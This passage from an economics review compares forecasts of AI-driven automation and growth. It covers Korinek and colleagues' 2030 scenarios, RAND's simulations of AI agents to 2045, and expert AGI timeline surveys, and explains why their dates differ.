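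The paper also mentions two forecasts for about 2025. One, from Hanson's earlier work on growth eras, was that world output would be moving to a doubling time of one to two years. The other was that cheap computers would match the human brain's processing power. The hardware forecast did well, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips with that much power cost about $15,000. But growth has not sped up as forecast, so the price of chips is a poor guide to the cost of a machine that can do any job.

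### How hard the remaining tasks are

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small tasks and rank them by difficulty, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Machines can do every task below a certain difficulty, and that threshold rises exponentially.

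If there is a hardest task, machines reach it at a definite date. The next table shows how long that takes at three speeds.

| Computing the hardest task needs, relative to today's limit | Years if the limit doubles every two years | If it doubles every six months | If it rises tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 million times | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 billion times | 60 | 15 | 9 |

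The first speed is Moore's Law, the second is roughly the growth rate of the computing used to train leading AI systems, and the third adds better algorithms. *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), a set of slides for a talk at the Bank of England, reports that each year training compute grows more than fourfold and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. But training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved, so spending has had to rise too, and spending cannot keep multiplying for decades.

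The amount of computing needed for full automation is even less certain than how fast computing will grow. In the GATE model, for example, the requirement can vary by a factor of 100 million, a gap that would take eight years to close even if computing grew tenfold every year.

There may also be no limit to how hard tasks can be. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, computing power rises steadily and automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Full automation then never arrives, and output and wages grow at about their historical pace. Korinek and Suh justify the alternative assumption, that task difficulty has a limit, by pointing out that the brain's own computing power is finite. But they add that society could choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges or priests, which would have the same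 effect as tasks too hard to automate.

Two other scenarios reach full automation in 20 years and in 5. Korinek and Suh chose these dates to match a May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, so the dates are assumptions and don't independently support his view. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek writes that the key difference between the scenarios is how task difficulty is distributed. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of hard tasks, and wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

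Wages can collapse before full automation because machines and people compete for the same work. Suppose one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. If there are nine units of capital per worker, machines can fully staff 90% of the tasks. Once machines are able to do more than 90%, there are too few of them to staff every task they could do, so people have to do some of that work too. A worker then earns only what a machine earns. More saving postpones this point by supplying more machines, but it does not change the date of full automation, because in the model computing improves at a fixed rate however much people save.

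### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026, and Anthropic describes it as the work of its economics team. Korinek lists affiliations with the institute and the University of Virginia, and Charles Jones works for Anthropic. The paper states that its views are the authors' own, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and one of the inputs comes from data on how people use its AI model, Claude.

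The model divides US workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which AI can affect. The others, such as electricians and construction workers, do work that AI cannot do in the model. Tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
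|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is for people who lose cognitive jobs to find other work. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions.

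| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

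The core calculation resembles Acemoglu's. It multiplies the labor share by the first three inputs, with the productivity gain in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or a productivity gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more because firms also add capital. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the three inputs rise by factors of 2.5, 3 and 2.7, which multiply to 20, so the effect on GDP is also 20 times as large.

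The 15% growth in the extreme scenario comes mostly from the speed of adoption. The assumed curves imply that AI does about 17% of human work at the start of 2029 and 30% a year later. That pace could not last, because cognitive work makes up only 62% of the total. Growth would then slow unless AI kept getting better at the same tasks or spread to physical work. The scenario therefore describes a rapid rise in the level of output, not a permanently higher growth rate. Even in its fastest year, growth is only half the rate that counts as explosive.

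Today's data cannot show which of the three scenarios is closest to reality, because all three start from the same readings for mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues find that they diverge almost entirely after 2027. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

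### Why research adds so little

AI speeds up research in these scenarios, but the effect is small. The model sets research spending as a share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32% larger, the research budget also grows by 32%. With λ/β at about 0.35, this larger budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%. By 2030 the increase is only 0.6%, because ideas take decades to accumulate.

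The model attributes almost none of the growth to research, but this is weak evidence against a research-led acceleration, because the model leaves out the feedback that would cause one. In the model, better ideas do not help AI take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues say that the assumed productivity gains already include any gains from AI improving itself, and they call their research effect a likely lower bound. Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so a research explosion may be what makes that scenario possible.

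Korinek is also a co-author of the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which includes this feedback and reaches a singularity.

### Where the capital comes from

The extreme scenario needs an enormous amount of capital very quickly. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises 3% for every 1% increase in what capital earns before depreciation, rather than modeling saving decisions. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital, but argue that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide can pay for it.

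The next table shows how the extreme scenario changes with this elasticity. The last row converts the additional capital into years of GDP, using the model's capital-to-output ratio of about 3.5.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Elasticity of 1 | 3 (main case) | 6 | Unlimited capital at the usual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | +21% | +32% | +37% | +43% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | −9% | +10% | +18% | +30% |
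| Net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Additional capital, in years of GDP | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Two years of American GDP is about $66 trillion. Nearly all of that capital would have to be added within three and a half years, which means investing more than half of GDP a year on top of normal investment. Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI investment, $7.6 trillion over five years, is far smaller. Even the substantial scenario needs additional investment of about 14% of GDP a year. Foreign savers could supply part of this, but the main case for 2030 seems to assume too much capital. With less capital, the same AI would produce less growth, and average wages could fall.

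Savers might also demand a much higher return. With η = 1, the Keynes–Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 16% for 15% growth, about twice the return in the main case. Korinek and colleagues plan to add this link between growth and interest rates to a later version and expect it could raise the return substantially.

The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out advances in robotics. It also leaves out catastrophes, policy responses, financial crises, the boost to demand from building data centers, and improvements in machines at tasks they did before 2024. It assumes that all workers within a group earn the same wage, so it gives only a rough picture of who loses.

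### Simulations to 2045

Sytsma (2025) looks further ahead in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND. The report compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI systems can fully replace workers and researchers. In the Agent World, the number of AI agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

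| | Average growth a year, 2025–2045 | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, output in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World. A few simulations with extremely fast growth greatly raise this average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be only about 65% larger. Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World in about 2% of the simulations.

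The simulations randomly choose a year between 2026 and 2030 for agents to begin replicating themselves, so they show what might follow if that happened soon, not whether it will. Growth usually stays well below explosive rates because computing limits the number of agents. The most important input is how many full-time AI workers a given amount of computing can support, which varies by a factor of 1,000. Another input is the share of output that goes to computing equipment, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%.

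The assumed fall in computing prices is also cautious. When prices fall 15% a year, a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing after 20 years. It would buy 256 times as much if prices halved every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected, although Sytsma caps the improvement at 100 times.

Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing self-replication forward by a year. The median estimate is about 60% of a year's GDP, at a discount rate of 8%. This overstates the benefit of earlier AI because the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same method gives a value of about 18% of GDP for an economy growing 1.8% a year without any AI agents. The estimate also assumes that hurrying does not make AI less safe.

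### Expert forecasts

Forecasters can give dates without a model. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when most of them would agree that an AI system existed that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. These dates assume it happens before 2100, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

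The extreme scenario for 2030 is far ahead of these forecasts. It assumes that AI can affect half of all human work by then, or about 80% of cognitive work. The scenario and the forecasts could still both be right, since AI could raise productivity on most cognitive work without outperforming excellent professionals in every occupation.

The panel's dates may be too late. The experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. But progress on software tasks may be a poor guide to progress on the last and hardest occupations, which determine the panel's date. Individual forecasts can also change quickly. According to FutureSearch, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026.

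The public's expectations also vary widely. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran each complete set of answers through their model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%.

### Why the dates differ

Much of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from comparing different events, and most of the dates are assumptions or judgments instead of results.

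| Source | Event | Date | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot example, after Trammell and Korinek | Robots become worth building | In 23 or 141 years | The cost of a robot and how fast it falls |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task | In 5 years, 20 years or never | Hinton's estimates, or a task distribution with no upper limit |
| Korinek and colleagues | Growth reaches 15% | 2030, in one scenario | Assumptions about capability and adoption |
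| Sytsma | AI agents replicate themselves | 2026–2030 | Random draws |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if this century | Expert judgment |

Adoption alone can take more than a decade. If AI use continued along the curves that Korinek and colleagues assume, it would rise from 10% to 90% of the work AI can affect in about 6 years in the extreme scenario, 9 in the substantial one, and 19 in the modest one.

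The assumed speed of technical progress matters even more over long periods, and it accounts for the difference between Jones and Tonetti's two simulated futures. Investment can have a similar effect. Growth accelerates almost at once in GATE because its planner spends so heavily on AI from the start, while Moll and Imas expect people and firms to adjust much more slowly.

Physical work may be the largest omission, since the expert forecasts and the scenarios for 2030 are both about cognitive tasks. In the earlier task model, making all cognitive work free would less than double output. For explosive growth to continue, machines would also have to build and operate other machines. AI that could design better robots would make this happen sooner, but the timing would still depend on how quickly the cost of robots fell and how much capital people were willing to supply.
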